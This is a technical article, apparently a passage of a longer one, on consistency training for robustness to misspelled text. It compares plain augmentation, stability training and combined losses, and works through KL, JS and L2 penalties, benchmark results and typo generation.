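# Consistency training between clean and misspelled text

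## Character noise and two ways to train against it

Consistency training trains a machine-learning model to produce the same output for two versions of an input. With misspelled text, the two versions are a correctly spelled passage and the same passage with typing errors. Such errors are common, and people can read past most of them. Models that classify, translate, search or generate text handle them less well because they learn mostly from correctly spelled text.

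Two training methods can help a model handle misspellings. Data augmentation adds misspelled copies of the training texts and keeps the original labels. Consistency training also makes misspelled copies, but it adds a term to the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) that grows as the model's behavior on the original and misspelled texts diverges. This term requires choosing a distance measure and tuning a weight, so it is worth adding only if it works better than augmentation alone.

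### What one wrong letter does to the input

A character perturbation changes the letters of a text in a way that lets a human reader still recover its meaning. Researchers usually build such noise from four edits, which *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) illustrates with the word "whale". Deleting a letter gives "whle", inserting one gives "wxhale", substituting one gives "whalz", and swapping two neighboring letters gives "wahle". A keyboard typo is a substitution in which the wrong letter comes from an adjacent key. The original text is the clean copy, written x, and the edited text is the noisy copy, written x′.

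These changes are small on the page, but most language models don't process text letter by letter. A tokenizer splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each piece. Common words have their own vocabulary entries, but the tokenizer breaks rarer strings, including nearly all misspelled words, into fragments.

*From Tokens to Words* (2024), a study of how language models reassemble split words, uses "development" as an example. Spelled correctly, the word is a single token. Without its "p" it becomes "de", "vel", "oment". With a stray "f" it becomes "dev", "elf", "op", "ment", which includes an unrelated English word, "elf". Swapping the "o" and "p" gives "de", "vel", "p", "oment". A single typo thus replaces the vector for "development" with three or four unrelated vectors and shifts every later word by two or three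 positions. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, show the same effect in the tokenizer of BERT, a widely used text encoder. It splits "natuee", a typo for "nature", into "nat", "ue" and "e", and they argue that no combination of those three embeddings comes near the embedding of "nature".

Models repair some of this fragmentation internally. *From Tokens to Words* split single-token words into fragments and checked whether the hidden state at the last fragment was closest to the vector of the whole word. Llama2-7B recovered the word more than 80% of the time at its best layer when the letters were right and only the split was artificial, but about 40% of the time when a typo had caused the split.

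### How much typos cost

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) drew attention to the problem by feeding noisy German, French and Czech to translation systems trained on clean text. They measured the output in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. On German, a subword system scored 34.22 on clean input, 3.39 when every word of four letters or more had two inner letters swapped, and 0.61 when every word had one keyboard typo. A system that read characters directly did little better, scoring 34.79, 9.25 and 6.40 on the same three inputs, so the tokenizer is not the only weak point. Filters that match particular runs of letters also fail when noise breaks the run.

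Those are extreme noise levels, since they alter almost every word. Natural errors, which Belinkov and Bisk collected from sources such as Wikipedia revisions and learners' essays, affected about 40% of the German words and still lowered the two systems' scores to 10.68 and 14.02. Google Translate fell from 38.7 to 18.6 on the German errors, and running Google's spell checker first brought it back only to 25.0. On Czech, the spell checker made the results slightly worse.

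More recent measurements use gentler noise. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several encoders on 24,000 clean examples per task and tested them at typo rates from 5 to 40%. They generated the typos with MulTypo, a tool that uses keyboard layouts and was introduced in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The tasks included SST-2, judging whether a film review is positive, and MNLI, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The encoders included RoBERTa, a later model of BERT's type, and PIXEL-base, which takes an image of the text as input and has no tokenizer.

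| Accuracy (%) at typo rate | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 92.3 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 73.5 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 86.1 |
| PIXEL-base, SST-2 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| BERT, MNLI | 76.2 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 65.5 | 58.1 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 83.2 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 67.2 |
| PIXEL-base, MNLI | 62.2 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 57.8 |

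At the 40% rate, BERT's token sequences were about 30% longer than on clean text, while PIXEL-base's input hardly changed length. PIXEL-base also lost far less accuracy, which fits the view that broken tokens cause much of the loss. But the two models also have different pretraining objectives, and PIXEL-base scores lower on clean text, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Typos still reduce the accuracy of large language models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one letter to a keyboard neighbor in 10% of the words of each prompt. Averaged over four reasoning benchmarks, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning switched on, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. The tests used 100 questions per benchmark, so it is less certain that extended reasoning makes the drop larger than that typos reduce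 accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also inserted fillers such as "um", which lengthen a prompt without misspelling any words. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean prompts, 84.0% with fillers and 70.6% with keyboard typos.

Other studies found smaller effects. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that character typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by roughly 2%. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on French text with missing apostrophes, missing accents or keyboard typos. At the higher of two noise levels, which altered 5 to 10% of words, average accuracy fell by only 0.63 to 1.79 points, and keyboard typos did the most damage.

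Part of the disagreement probably comes from which parts of the text the noise could change. Yu and colleagues left numerals unchanged. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, damaged numbers were the main source of failures on GSM8K, and a reader may be unable to recover the original number from a typo. Such noise is no longer label-preserving, since it can change the correct answer, and we should not expect any training method to overcome it. For ordinary typos, there seems to be much room for improvement in small encoders and rather little in the largest models.

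### Three training objectives

The same notation describes both remedies and their combination. Let y be the correct label of the clean text x, and let ℓ(x, y) be the label loss, usually the cross-entropy −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Let D(x, x′) be a distance between the model's behavior on x and on its misspelled copy x′. The consistency penalty is λD, where λ > 0 is the penalty weight.

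Plain augmentation:

$$L_{\text{aug}} = \ell(x, y) + \ell(x', y)$$

Stability training:

$$L_{\text{stab}} = \ell(x, y) + \lambda\, D(x, x')$$

Combined training:

$$L_{\text{comb}} = \ell(x, y) + \ell(x', y) + \lambda\, D(x, x')$$

The distance can be measured between the two predicted probability distributions (output matching) or between two internal vectors (representation matching). The formulas hold for either.

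The two methods differ in which copies of the text carry a label loss. In plain augmentation both copies do, and only their shared label connects them. In stability training only the clean copy does, and a penalty pulls the model's prediction on the noisy copy toward its prediction on the clean one. The label therefore affects the noisy prediction only indirectly, and if the clean prediction is wrong, the penalty pulls the noisy prediction toward the same mistake. Combined training applies the label loss to both copies and also compares their predictions.

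Stability training differs from plain augmentation in two ways, since it adds the penalty and removes the label from the noisy copy. An experiment that compares the two methods therefore can't show which change caused a difference in results. Comparing combined training with the same run at λ = 0 isolates the penalty, because combined training without the penalty is exactly plain augmentation as written above.

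"Augmentation" also refers to more than one method. Belinkov and Bisk replaced the clean training set with a fixed noisy one, and Karpukhin and colleagues trained on a single, partly noised version of each sentence. Neither method has a separate ℓ(x, y) term, so if a combined run beats such a baseline, some of the gain may come from the labeled clean copy rather than from the penalty.

### Where the penalty came from

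Stability training began with images. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, had noticed that image networks could give very different outputs for pictures that look identical to people. In one pair of neighboring video frames, the score for "fox" was 27% in the first and 63% in the second. Compression, resizing and cropping caused similar jumps. Their objective was

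$$L(x, x'; \theta) = L_0(x; \theta) + \alpha\, D(f(x), f(x'))$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, L₀ is the loss of the original task, f is the network's output and α is the penalty weight. This is the stability formula above in other letters. To make x′ they added Gaussian noise, a small independent random number at every pixel. They chose it as a general stand-in, because in their view a network hardened against one specific distortion gains little protection against others.

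They did not apply L₀ to the noisy image because plain augmentation with Gaussian noise had caused underfitting. A network that ranks images by similarity could no longer learn its original task well when trained this way. Its ranking score fell from 7,312 without augmentation to 6,300 with noise of standard deviation 0.1 (on pixel values from 0 to 1) and 5,065 with 0.2. With stability training, the score on undistorted images was 7,368.

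For classification, they tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Stability training left accuracy on the original images almost unchanged, at 77.9% compared with 77.8% without it. On heavily compressed JPEG versions, it raised accuracy from 61.1% to 67.9%, although training had used Gaussian noise and no compression. It required only a short fine-tuning of the network's last layers. However, the comparison network was trained without any noise, so this test doesn't show whether stability training works better than augmentation. The evidence for that comes from the ranking network and covers only one kind of noise.

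A detail of the classification loss has some practical weight. Zheng and colleagues call their distance the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, but the formula they print is

$$-\sum_j P(y_j \mid x)\, \log P(y_j \mid x')$$

which is the cross-entropy between the two predictions. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, a measure of how undecided that prediction is. Suppose the model gives 70% and 30% to two classes on both copies. The KL divergence is zero, as it should be for identical outputs, while the cross-entropy is about 0.61. Someone who implements the printed formula will therefore see a penalty that stays above zero when the copies agree, and one that can also shrink if the clean prediction simply becomes more confident. The two versions train the model identically only if the clean side is held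 fixed.

The original idea also fits text less well than images. Zheng and colleagues wanted a function that is flat in a small neighborhood of each image, and a little Gaussian noise keeps the image within that neighborhood. A typo moves the text outside such a neighborhood when the tokenizer replaces one vector with four. The clean and misspelled copies look similar to a human reader but are far apart in the numbers that enter the network, so the penalty has to train the model to treat them alike.

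### The baseline to beat

Early results for noise training on text were discouraging. When Belinkov and Bisk trained their character-based German system on swapped letters, it scored 34.76 on swaps but only 4.78 on keyboard typos and 13.37 on natural errors, slightly below the 14.02 it scored on natural errors without noise training. Training on natural errors raised that score to 34.59 but lowered the score on clean text from 34.79 to 25.79.

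Karpukhin and colleagues got a better result with a milder, more varied mixture of noise. During training, each token had a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance of each of the four edits. They drew the edits afresh each time, so a sentence rarely appeared twice with the same mistakes. They tested the model, a transformer whose encoder builds each word from its characters, on natural misspellings it had never trained on. With natural errors in 39% of the German tokens, BLEU rose from 12.49 to 23.34. It rose from 11.48 to 19.43 for French, with errors in 54% of tokens, and from 16.64 to 18.91 for Czech, with errors in 25%. On clean text, BLEU changed by −0.67 for German, +0.33 for French and −0.39 for Czech.

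The choice of edits mattered. Removing deletion from the mixture lowered the German score on natural errors from 23.34 to 14.96, and removing insertion lowered it to 18.81. Removing swaps lowered it by only 0.27. Belinkov and Bisk had used neither deletion nor insertion, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that these two edits help because they shift the distances between letters, which their character encoder would otherwise rely on. If so, the ranking of edits may not hold for models with a subword tokenizer.

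The gains also had limits. Noise training added 0.22 BLEU on German text with errors in only 2.4% of tokens. It made no clear difference on Reddit posts, which are difficult more because of slang, new names and emoticons than because of typos. On heavily misspelled German, the augmented system still scored ten points lower than on clean text.

A penalty might recover some of those ten points, but it might not if the model already trains on noisy text with the right labels. Suppose training drives the label losses on both the clean and noisy copies to zero. The model then puts all its probability on the right answer for both copies, so the two predictions are equal and an output-matching penalty is also zero. Any benefit has to come from examples the model has not yet fitted, from information in the full clean prediction that a single label lacks, from internal vectors that labels constrain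 only loosely, or from unlabeled text.

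## Choosing the loss: what each term does to the model

We can compare the terms of the loss using a small made-up example. A classifier reads a positive film review and assigns probabilities to two classes, positive and negative. On the clean copy, it predicts p = (0.9, 0.1). On a noisy copy with a few typos, it predicts q = (0.6, 0.4). Both predictions pick the right class, but the typos make the model much less confident.

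The label loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats on the clean copy and −ln 0.6 = 0.511 nats on the noisy copy. Plain augmentation adds these two losses. A consistency penalty does not use the label and measures how far apart p and q are.

### Distances between two predictions

The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j} = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.226$$

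$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} = 0.311$$

KL(p‖q) weights each class by its clean probability, so it is large when a class with high clean probability has low probability on the noisy copy. KL(q‖p) weights by noisy probability instead, so it is large when typos move probability onto a class whose clean probability was close to zero. The gap between the two widens as the clean prediction gets sharper. With p = (0.999, 0.001) and the same q, KL(p‖q) rises to 0.503 and KL(q‖p) to 2.091.

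The value 0.503 is close to 0.511, the label loss on the noisy copy, because KL(p‖q) approaches that loss, −ln q₁, as the clean prediction approaches certainty in the true class. On a training example that the model fits well, this penalty therefore nearly duplicates a term that plain augmentation already includes.

The JS divergence averages the KL divergence of each prediction from their midpoint, here (0.75, 0.25), which gives 0.063. Swapping the two predictions doesn't change it, and it never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693, whereas KL has no upper limit.

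Squared L2 distance adds up the squared differences between two lists of numbers. For the probabilities in the example, it is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Some methods apply it instead to the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Adding the same constant to all of one copy's logits leaves its prediction unchanged but can change the distance. Logits of (1.10, −1.10) and (0.20, −0.20) produce the example's two predictions and have a squared distance of 1.61. Logits of (2.20, 0) and (0.41, 0) produce the same predictions but have a squared distance of 3.21. Subtracting each copy's average logit first makes the distance depend only on the predictions.

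### How hard each term pushes

Training follows the gradient of a loss, so the size of the loss matters less than its slope. Let z′ be the logits of the noisy copy. Suppose that the clean prediction serves as a fixed target, so that the penalty moves only the noisy side. Programmers call this a stop-gradient. The slopes are then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z'_j}\left[-\ln q_y\right] = q_j - e_j, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z'_j}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = q_j - p_j$$

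where e is the label written as a distribution, here (1, 0). The label loss has gradient (−0.4, 0.4) and the penalty (−0.3, 0.3). Training steps go against the gradient, so both terms raise the logit of the true class, and the label does so more strongly.

The other distances have more complicated slopes. The table gives the size of the push on the true class's logit for the example and for a worse case, where typos make the model confidently wrong. The clean prediction is (0.9, 0.1) in both cases, and every push is toward the true class.

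| Term | Value at q = (0.6, 0.4) | Push | Value at q = (0.01, 0.99) | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label loss | 0.511 | 0.400 | 4.605 | 0.990 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.226 | 0.300 | 3.821 | 0.890 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.311 | 0.430 | 2.225 | 0.067 |
| JS | 0.063 | 0.083 | 0.499 | 0.022 |
| Squared L2, probabilities | 0.180 | 0.288 | 1.584 | 0.035 |
| Squared L2, centered logits | 1.605 | 1.792 | 23.07 | 6.792 |

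In the worse case, KL(q‖p), JS and squared L2 on probabilities have large values but small gradients, because their gradients contain the factor q₁q₂, which is close to zero when the noisy prediction is confident. They therefore do little to correct an example whose prediction a typo has completely flipped. KL(p‖q) has a large gradient on such an example, and squared L2 on logits has the largest. A large gradient helps if the flipped examples are real failures, but JS, with its small gradient, does less damage if some of the typos changed the meaning of the text.

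The table also shows that a penalty weight tuned for one distance does not carry over to another. At q = (0.6, 0.4), JS would need a weight more than three times as large to produce as large a gradient as KL(p‖q).

### The softened target

In combined training the noisy copy receives both gradients. Their sum is

$$(q - e) + \lambda (q - p) = (1+\lambda)\left(q - \frac{e + \lambda p}{1+\lambda}\right)$$

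This is 1 + λ times the gradient of an ordinary cross-entropy loss whose target is a mixture of the label and the clean prediction. With λ = 1, the target is (0.95, 0.05). Combined training with KL(p‖q) and a stop-gradient is therefore equivalent to plain augmentation, except that the noisy copy gets a softer target and its loss is weighted by 1 + λ.

The second change, the extra weight on noisy text, has nothing to do with consistency. A run at λ = 0 removes both changes, so a gain over that run could come from the extra weight alone. A run with ordinary labels and a weight of 1 + λ on the noisy copy's label loss would show whether it does.

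Without the stop-gradient, the penalty also moves the clean prediction. Its slope on the clean logit of the true class is

$$p_1\left(\ln\frac{p_1}{q_1} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right) = 0.9\,(0.405 - 0.226) = 0.161$$

The clean label loss has slope −0.100 with respect to the same logit. With λ = 1 the total slope is +0.061, so a training step makes the clean prediction less confident in the right answer. Agreement improves partly because the clean prediction, which was the better of the two, gets worse.

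Now suppose the model misreads the clean copy and predicts p = (0.2, 0.8), while the noisy copy still gives (0.6, 0.4). The label term's gradient pushes the true class's noisy logit up by 0.4, and the unweighted penalty's gradient pushes it down by the same amount. At λ = 1 the softened target is (0.6, 0.4), so the noisy prediction stays where it is. Above λ = 5/3 the target favors the wrong class. Stability training puts no label on the noisy copy, so the noisy prediction moves toward the clean copy's wrong prediction at any positive weight.

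Meanwhile, the clean label loss pushes the clean prediction toward the right class with a force of 0.8, and the target improves as that prediction does. The harm should therefore be greatest early in training and on examples that the model never fits. The same penalty can help when the label is wrong, because it then weakens the label's pull.

### The penalty inside plain augmentation

Plain augmentation has no term that compares the two copies, yet it favors agreement. With two classes, a single number describes a prediction: the log-odds s = ln(q₁/q₂) of the true class. The label loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)), and its second derivative is q₁(1 − q₁). Suppose that s varies from copy to copy around a mean of s̄, which corresponds to a probability of q̄. Expanding the loss around s̄ and averaging over the copies gives

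$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(s)\right] \approx \ell(\bar s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$$

The first-order term is zero because deviations from the mean sum to zero. The last term contains no label and grows with the spread of the model's outputs over the copies, which is what a consistency penalty measures.

In the example, the log-odds are 2.197 on the clean copy and 0.405 on the noisy one, with a mean of 1.301. The label loss averages 0.308 over the two copies, but it would be 0.241 if both copies had the mean log-odds. The disagreement therefore adds 0.067, which matches the value given by the formula.

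The same expansion gives the strength of this implicit penalty. If the log-odds of the two copies differ by a small amount Δ, KL in either direction is about ½q̄(1 − q̄)Δ². The summed label losses ℓ(x, y) + ℓ(x′, y) exceed twice the loss at the mean by about half that amount. The example fits well despite its large Δ: the excess is 0.135, and half the average of the two KL values is 0.134. Plain augmentation therefore behaves roughly as if it already had a symmetric KL penalty with a weight of one half. Adding an explicit KL penalty with λ = 1 triples the pressure toward agreement.

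Both the implicit and the explicit KL penalty contain the factor q̄(1 − q̄), which falls from 0.25 at even odds to 0.01 at 99% confidence, so both shrink as the model fits its training examples. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* finds the same link by starting from the KL penalty. It expands the penalty for images with small Gaussian noise and obtains the Fisher information matrix, which it identifies with the curvature of the cross-entropy loss.

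The idea that noise amounts to a penalty is an old one. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, added small random numbers to a network's inputs, with mean zero and variance η². For squared error, the noisy training loss equals the clean loss plus η² times a term that, for the purpose of finding the best network, reduces to

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

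averaged over the data, where y_k are the outputs and x_i the inputs. This is a Tikhonov regularizer, a penalty on steep functions. The reduction relies on a large data set and a network flexible enough to fit the average target at each input. For cross-entropy, Bishop found the same squared slopes divided by y(1 − y). Rewritten in log-odds, that is the factor q̄(1 − q̄) from the expansion above.

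Typos do not satisfy these conditions, because they replace whole tokens and so move the input in large jumps that do not average to zero. In *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, Dao, Gu and colleagues (2018) removed part of the problem by expanding the loss in terms of features, the internal numbers from which a linear classifier makes its prediction. The transformation can then be of any kind, including a change of letters. Their approximate loss is the label loss at the average features of the transformed copies, plus a penalty on the variance of the output around that average.

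The first part matters for typos because the average features of misspelled copies differ from those of the clean text, so augmentation teaches the model what misspelled text looks like as well as penalizing spread. However, Dao and colleagues assume that the transformation changes the features only slightly, which is doubtful for a model that has never trained on typos. They tested the approximation on small images with rotation, cropping and blur. The version with the variance term followed the true loss more closely than feature averaging alone.

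For squared error, the split is exact however large the change. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) uses it to predict test error when only the last layer of a network is trained. The theory covers noise that shifts the average features, as typos do, and transformations that change the label, which add one more term. The paper also shows that augmentation can reduce the variance of the fitted model without steadily increasing its bias. However, the theory assumes that the average and spread of the features vary smoothly with the input. It also assumes that the features stay fixed, whereas fine-tuning a text model normally changes them.

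Experiments on images support the idea of an implicit penalty. Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, trained classifiers on several altered copies of each image using two losses. The first averages the label losses, so the model has to predict the label from each copy alone. The second averages the logits before computing a single loss, so predictions can differ between copies as long as the averaged logits give the right label. They then added a symmetric KL penalty with λ = 1 to each loss.

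| Accuracy (%) | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, averaged losses | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| CIFAR-100, averaged logits | 64.3 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet, averaged losses | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| ImageNet, averaged logits | 69.6 | 80.4 |

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the penalty added about 11 points when nothing else made the copies agree. It added less than one point when each copy already had its own label loss, as in plain augmentation. The ImageNet results closely match these, though they come from single runs.

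### What theory proves for an explicit penalty

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) give the strongest theoretical argument that a penalty beats augmentation, in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*. They compare plain augmentation with stability training that matches representations. Their main assumption is that augmentation preserves the label exactly, so y has the same distribution given x or x′.

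Their first theorem concerns linear regression with d input dimensions, N clean examples and label noise of variance σ². The augmentation disturbs d_aug of the dimensions, and the penalty weight is infinite, so the two copies must have identical representations. The expected excess errors are

$$\text{penalty: } \frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{augmentation: } \frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}} + d')\,\sigma^2}{N}$$

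where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug and depends on the augmentation. With 30 dimensions, 50 examples, σ² = 1 and 20 disturbed dimensions, the penalty gives an error of 0.2 and augmentation gives something between 0.2 and 0.6. The constraint removes the disturbed dimensions from the problem. Augmentation keeps them, and each altered copy repeats the random error in the original label, so extra copies cannot average that error away.

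In this limit, adding a label loss on the noisy copy makes no difference. The clean and noisy copies get identical predictions and so have identical losses, which means combined training would find the same solution. The theorem therefore supports the penalty itself as well as the removal of the noisy copy's label.

The theorem requires the correct answer not to depend on the "disturbed dimensions", meaning every direction in which the augmentation moves the input. A reader's understanding of misspelled text meets that condition, but the features of an encoder trained on clean text do not. Typos lower accuracy because they move the features in directions that the classifier uses. A linear classifier on fixed features would have to stop using those directions to become consistent. The theorem is therefore relevant only if training can change the features so that meaning and spelling errors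 occupy separate directions.

A second theorem covers augmentation that changes the correct answer somewhat. With the best finite weight on the consistency penalty, the excess error shrinks to zero as the clean data grow. That weight depends on how badly the noise distorts the answer. Data augmentation leaves a permanent error because it trains on altered inputs with labels that no longer fit them. This is a good argument for stability training with aggressive noise, but it does not extend to combined training, which puts the same labels on the noisy copies.

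Yang and colleagues compare upper bounds on the error of a two-layer neural network. The penalty's advantage is greatest when the augmentation is strong and each example has few altered copies, and with enough copies the two bounds coincide. The advantage also shrank in their experiments with 10,000 labeled CIFAR-100 images, from 2.1 points with one altered copy per image to 1.0 with fifteen. This matters for text because generating new typos in every pass, as Karpukhin and colleagues did, gives each sentence many misspelled forms over a long training run.

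Yang and colleagues also found that the penalty's advantage over augmentation depended on its weight, λ. In one series, augmentation reached 69.4%, while the penalty reached 68.6% at λ = 1, 70.6% at λ = 5, 70.5% at λ = 10 and 68.7% at λ = 20. When the images went through ten random transformations in a row instead of one, the penalty fell from 2.1 points ahead of augmentation to 0.7 behind. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to enforcing agreement where the transformations had changed the label.

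Their last theorem covers classification and uses unlabeled data. It assumes that the sets of altered copies overlap enough to connect the examples of each class. Two long reviews almost never share a misspelled version, so typos are unlikely to satisfy this assumption except in very short texts such as search queries.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, prove an upper bound on a model's error under the worst transformation of each input. The bound depends on three quantities: the model's error on clean training data, the summed absolute differences between its outputs on clean and transformed copies, and a term for its complexity. Reducing the output differences lowers the bound but, as they acknowledge, does not guarantee a lower error. They also give a bound for worst-case augmentation with no penalty on those differences.

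Their assumptions are demanding. One is that the output for a transformed copy is closer to the output for its original than to that for any other example. The film review violates this assumption. Its noisy prediction of 0.6 is 0.3 away from its clean prediction, so any other review with a positive-class probability between 0.3 and 0.9 is closer. A two-class data set of ordinary size will contain many such reviews. The bound also concerns the worst transformation, while typo training usually draws edits at random.

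Wang and colleagues' theorem uses absolute differences between probabilities. For practical training, they recommend the squared L2 loss in their title, computed on logits, because absolute differences have no derivative at zero and the softmax weakens gradients. In their image tests, the penalty clearly made outputs more alike across transformations, but they found no clear evidence that it changed worst-case accuracy compared with augmentation alone. On handwritten digits with altered texture, for instance, an invariance score rose from 0.992 to 1.000, while worst-case accuracy went from 99.02% to 99.05%.

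The theory gives good reasons to expect a consistency penalty to help when data are scarce, there are few noisy copies, and the noise preserves the label. But none of the theorems here shows that a penalty of ordinary weight improves a text model that already trains on fresh, correctly labeled typos.

### Why agreement cannot be the only goal

A model that answers (0.5, 0.5) to every text is useless but perfectly consistent, so its penalty is zero under every output distance in the table. The label loss on the clean copy prevents this collapse, because a constant answer gives a loss of 0.693 nats per example when the two classes are equally common. In combined training, the label loss on the noisy copy also helps prevent it.

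The protection depends on the weight λ. In the film review example, stability training has a loss of 0.105 + 0.226λ, so above λ = 2.6 the constant answer would have a lower loss than the model's current predictions. A model that gets both copies right would have an even lower loss, so the constant answer is not the best solution. But a large weight can push the model toward less confident predictions before it has learned to make correct ones.

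A stop-gradient does not prevent collapse by itself. The target comes from the same weights as the prediction on the misspelled text, so a model that gives the same output for every input still matches its targets. Training without labels needs something else to keep the outputs for different texts apart, such as fixed targets from a frozen copy of the original model.

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes this conflict for typos with two terms. Stability means that a text and its misspelled versions map to the same code, and fidelity means that the codes keep enough information to do the task. Before classification, the method groups words and gives each group one code. In one of the paper's examples, "aut" is a possible typo of both "at" and "aunt", so if all typos of a word must share its code, "at" and "aunt" must share one too.

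The requirement then spreads from word to word. "At" and "about" have no typo in common, but a chain of other words with shared typos connects them, so perfect stability puts them in the same group. Jones and colleagues therefore choose groups by a weighted sum,

$$\Phi = \gamma\,\mathrm{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}$$

where Stab counts, with more weight for common words, how many different codes a word's typos can receive, and Fid measures how much information is lost when words share a code. Both have a minus sign, so higher is better. The weight γ runs from 0, which gives full stability, to 1, which gives each word its own code.

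The label term in the training loss preserves fidelity, and λ sets the balance between fidelity and consistency. The two conflict less in a model that reads whole sentences, since the context usually shows whether "aut" stands for "at" or "aunt". They still conflict where one letter decides the meaning. A random edit can turn "not good" into "now good", and a penalty that pushes the model to make the same prediction for both removes a distinction that the task requires. This is a second reason to use noise that preserves labels, in addition to the wrong labels that augmentation would otherwise give such copies.

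### Matching outputs or internal vectors

Representation matching usually uses either squared L2 distance or cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If the clean copy has the internal vector h = (4, 3) and the noisy copy has h′ = (5, 0), the squared L2 distance is 10 and the cosine distance is 0.2.

If the network shrinks all its internal vectors to a tenth of their length, the squared L2 distance drops to 0.1 while the cosine distance remains 0.2. A later layer can multiply the vectors by ten, so the predictions and the label loss need not change. The label loss keeps the outputs from collapsing, but it does not stop the network from lowering the squared L2 distance this way. Using cosine distance avoids the problem, and so does scaling every vector to length one, which makes squared L2 exactly twice the cosine distance.

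Equal internal vectors guarantee equal predictions if the layers above receive no other input, but the converse does not hold. If the classifier computes its log-odds as a weighted sum of the two components, weights of (3, 1) give 15 for both vectors above, so the predictions are identical even though the penalty is 10. With weights of (0, 1), the log-odds fall from 3 to 0, which lowers the predicted probability from about 95% to 50%. Representation matching applies the same penalty in both cases. It penalizes differences that do not affect the prediction, and a small distance between vectors does not ensure a small change in the prediction.

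Output matching measures only what the task uses. Another reason to prefer KL between outputs, given by Botev and colleagues, is that it has the same unit as the label loss. This makes λ = 1 a natural starting point, and in their tests that value was close to the best. The scale of a squared distance between vectors depends on the layer and the number of dimensions, so it has no similar natural starting point.

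For a classifier with two classes, output matching supplies only one number per example, and its gradient fades as both predictions become confident. Representation matching compares internal vectors with hundreds of components, and it can continue to train the model after the label losses have become small. It can also help with tasks that the labels do not cover. It is the natural choice for a model that outputs a vector instead of class probabilities, such as the image-ranking network for which Zheng and colleagues used L2 distance.

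A typo can turn one token into four, so the fifth vector of the clean copy and the fifth vector of the misspelled copy may belong to different words. Comparing the copies position by position would then penalize the model for giving different words different vectors. The loss has to compare either a single vector for each whole text or vectors that have first been aligned by word. Matching outputs avoids the problem when the model makes one prediction per text, but not when it labels every token or generates a sequence.

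## Making the noisy copy and writing the training step

One training step has five parts: making a noisy copy, running the model on both copies, computing the label losses and the penalty, choosing which predictions the penalty can change, and updating the weights. Making the noisy copy is harder with text than with images because the noise must not change the correct answer. Computing the penalty is also harder because it has to compare two texts that the tokenizer has split into different numbers of pieces.

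### Generating typos

*NAT* (Namysl, Behnke and Köhler, 2020) generates typos with a character confusion matrix to train systems that tag the names of people, places and organizations in text. Each row gives the probability of every possible replacement for one character. An extra symbol, ε, stands for an empty position, so replacing ε with a letter is an insertion, and replacing a letter with ε is a deletion.

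For the word "river", the procedure runs as follows:

1. Put an ε before the first letter and after every letter: ε r ε i ε v ε e ε r ε.
2. Draw a replacement for each of the eleven symbols from its row of the matrix. Suppose the ε between "i" and "v" becomes "e", the letter "e" becomes ε, and the rest stay as they are: ε r ε i e v ε ε ε r ε.
3. Remove every ε, which leaves "rievr".

Their training matrix has a single setting, the noise rate η. Each ε becomes a letter with probability η/3. Each letter disappears with probability η/3, changes into another letter with probability η/3, and otherwise stays. All replacement letters are equally likely. A word of K letters has K + 1 gaps, so the expected number of edits is

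$$(K+1)\frac{\eta}{3} + 2K\,\frac{\eta}{3} = \left(K + \tfrac{1}{3}\right)\eta$$

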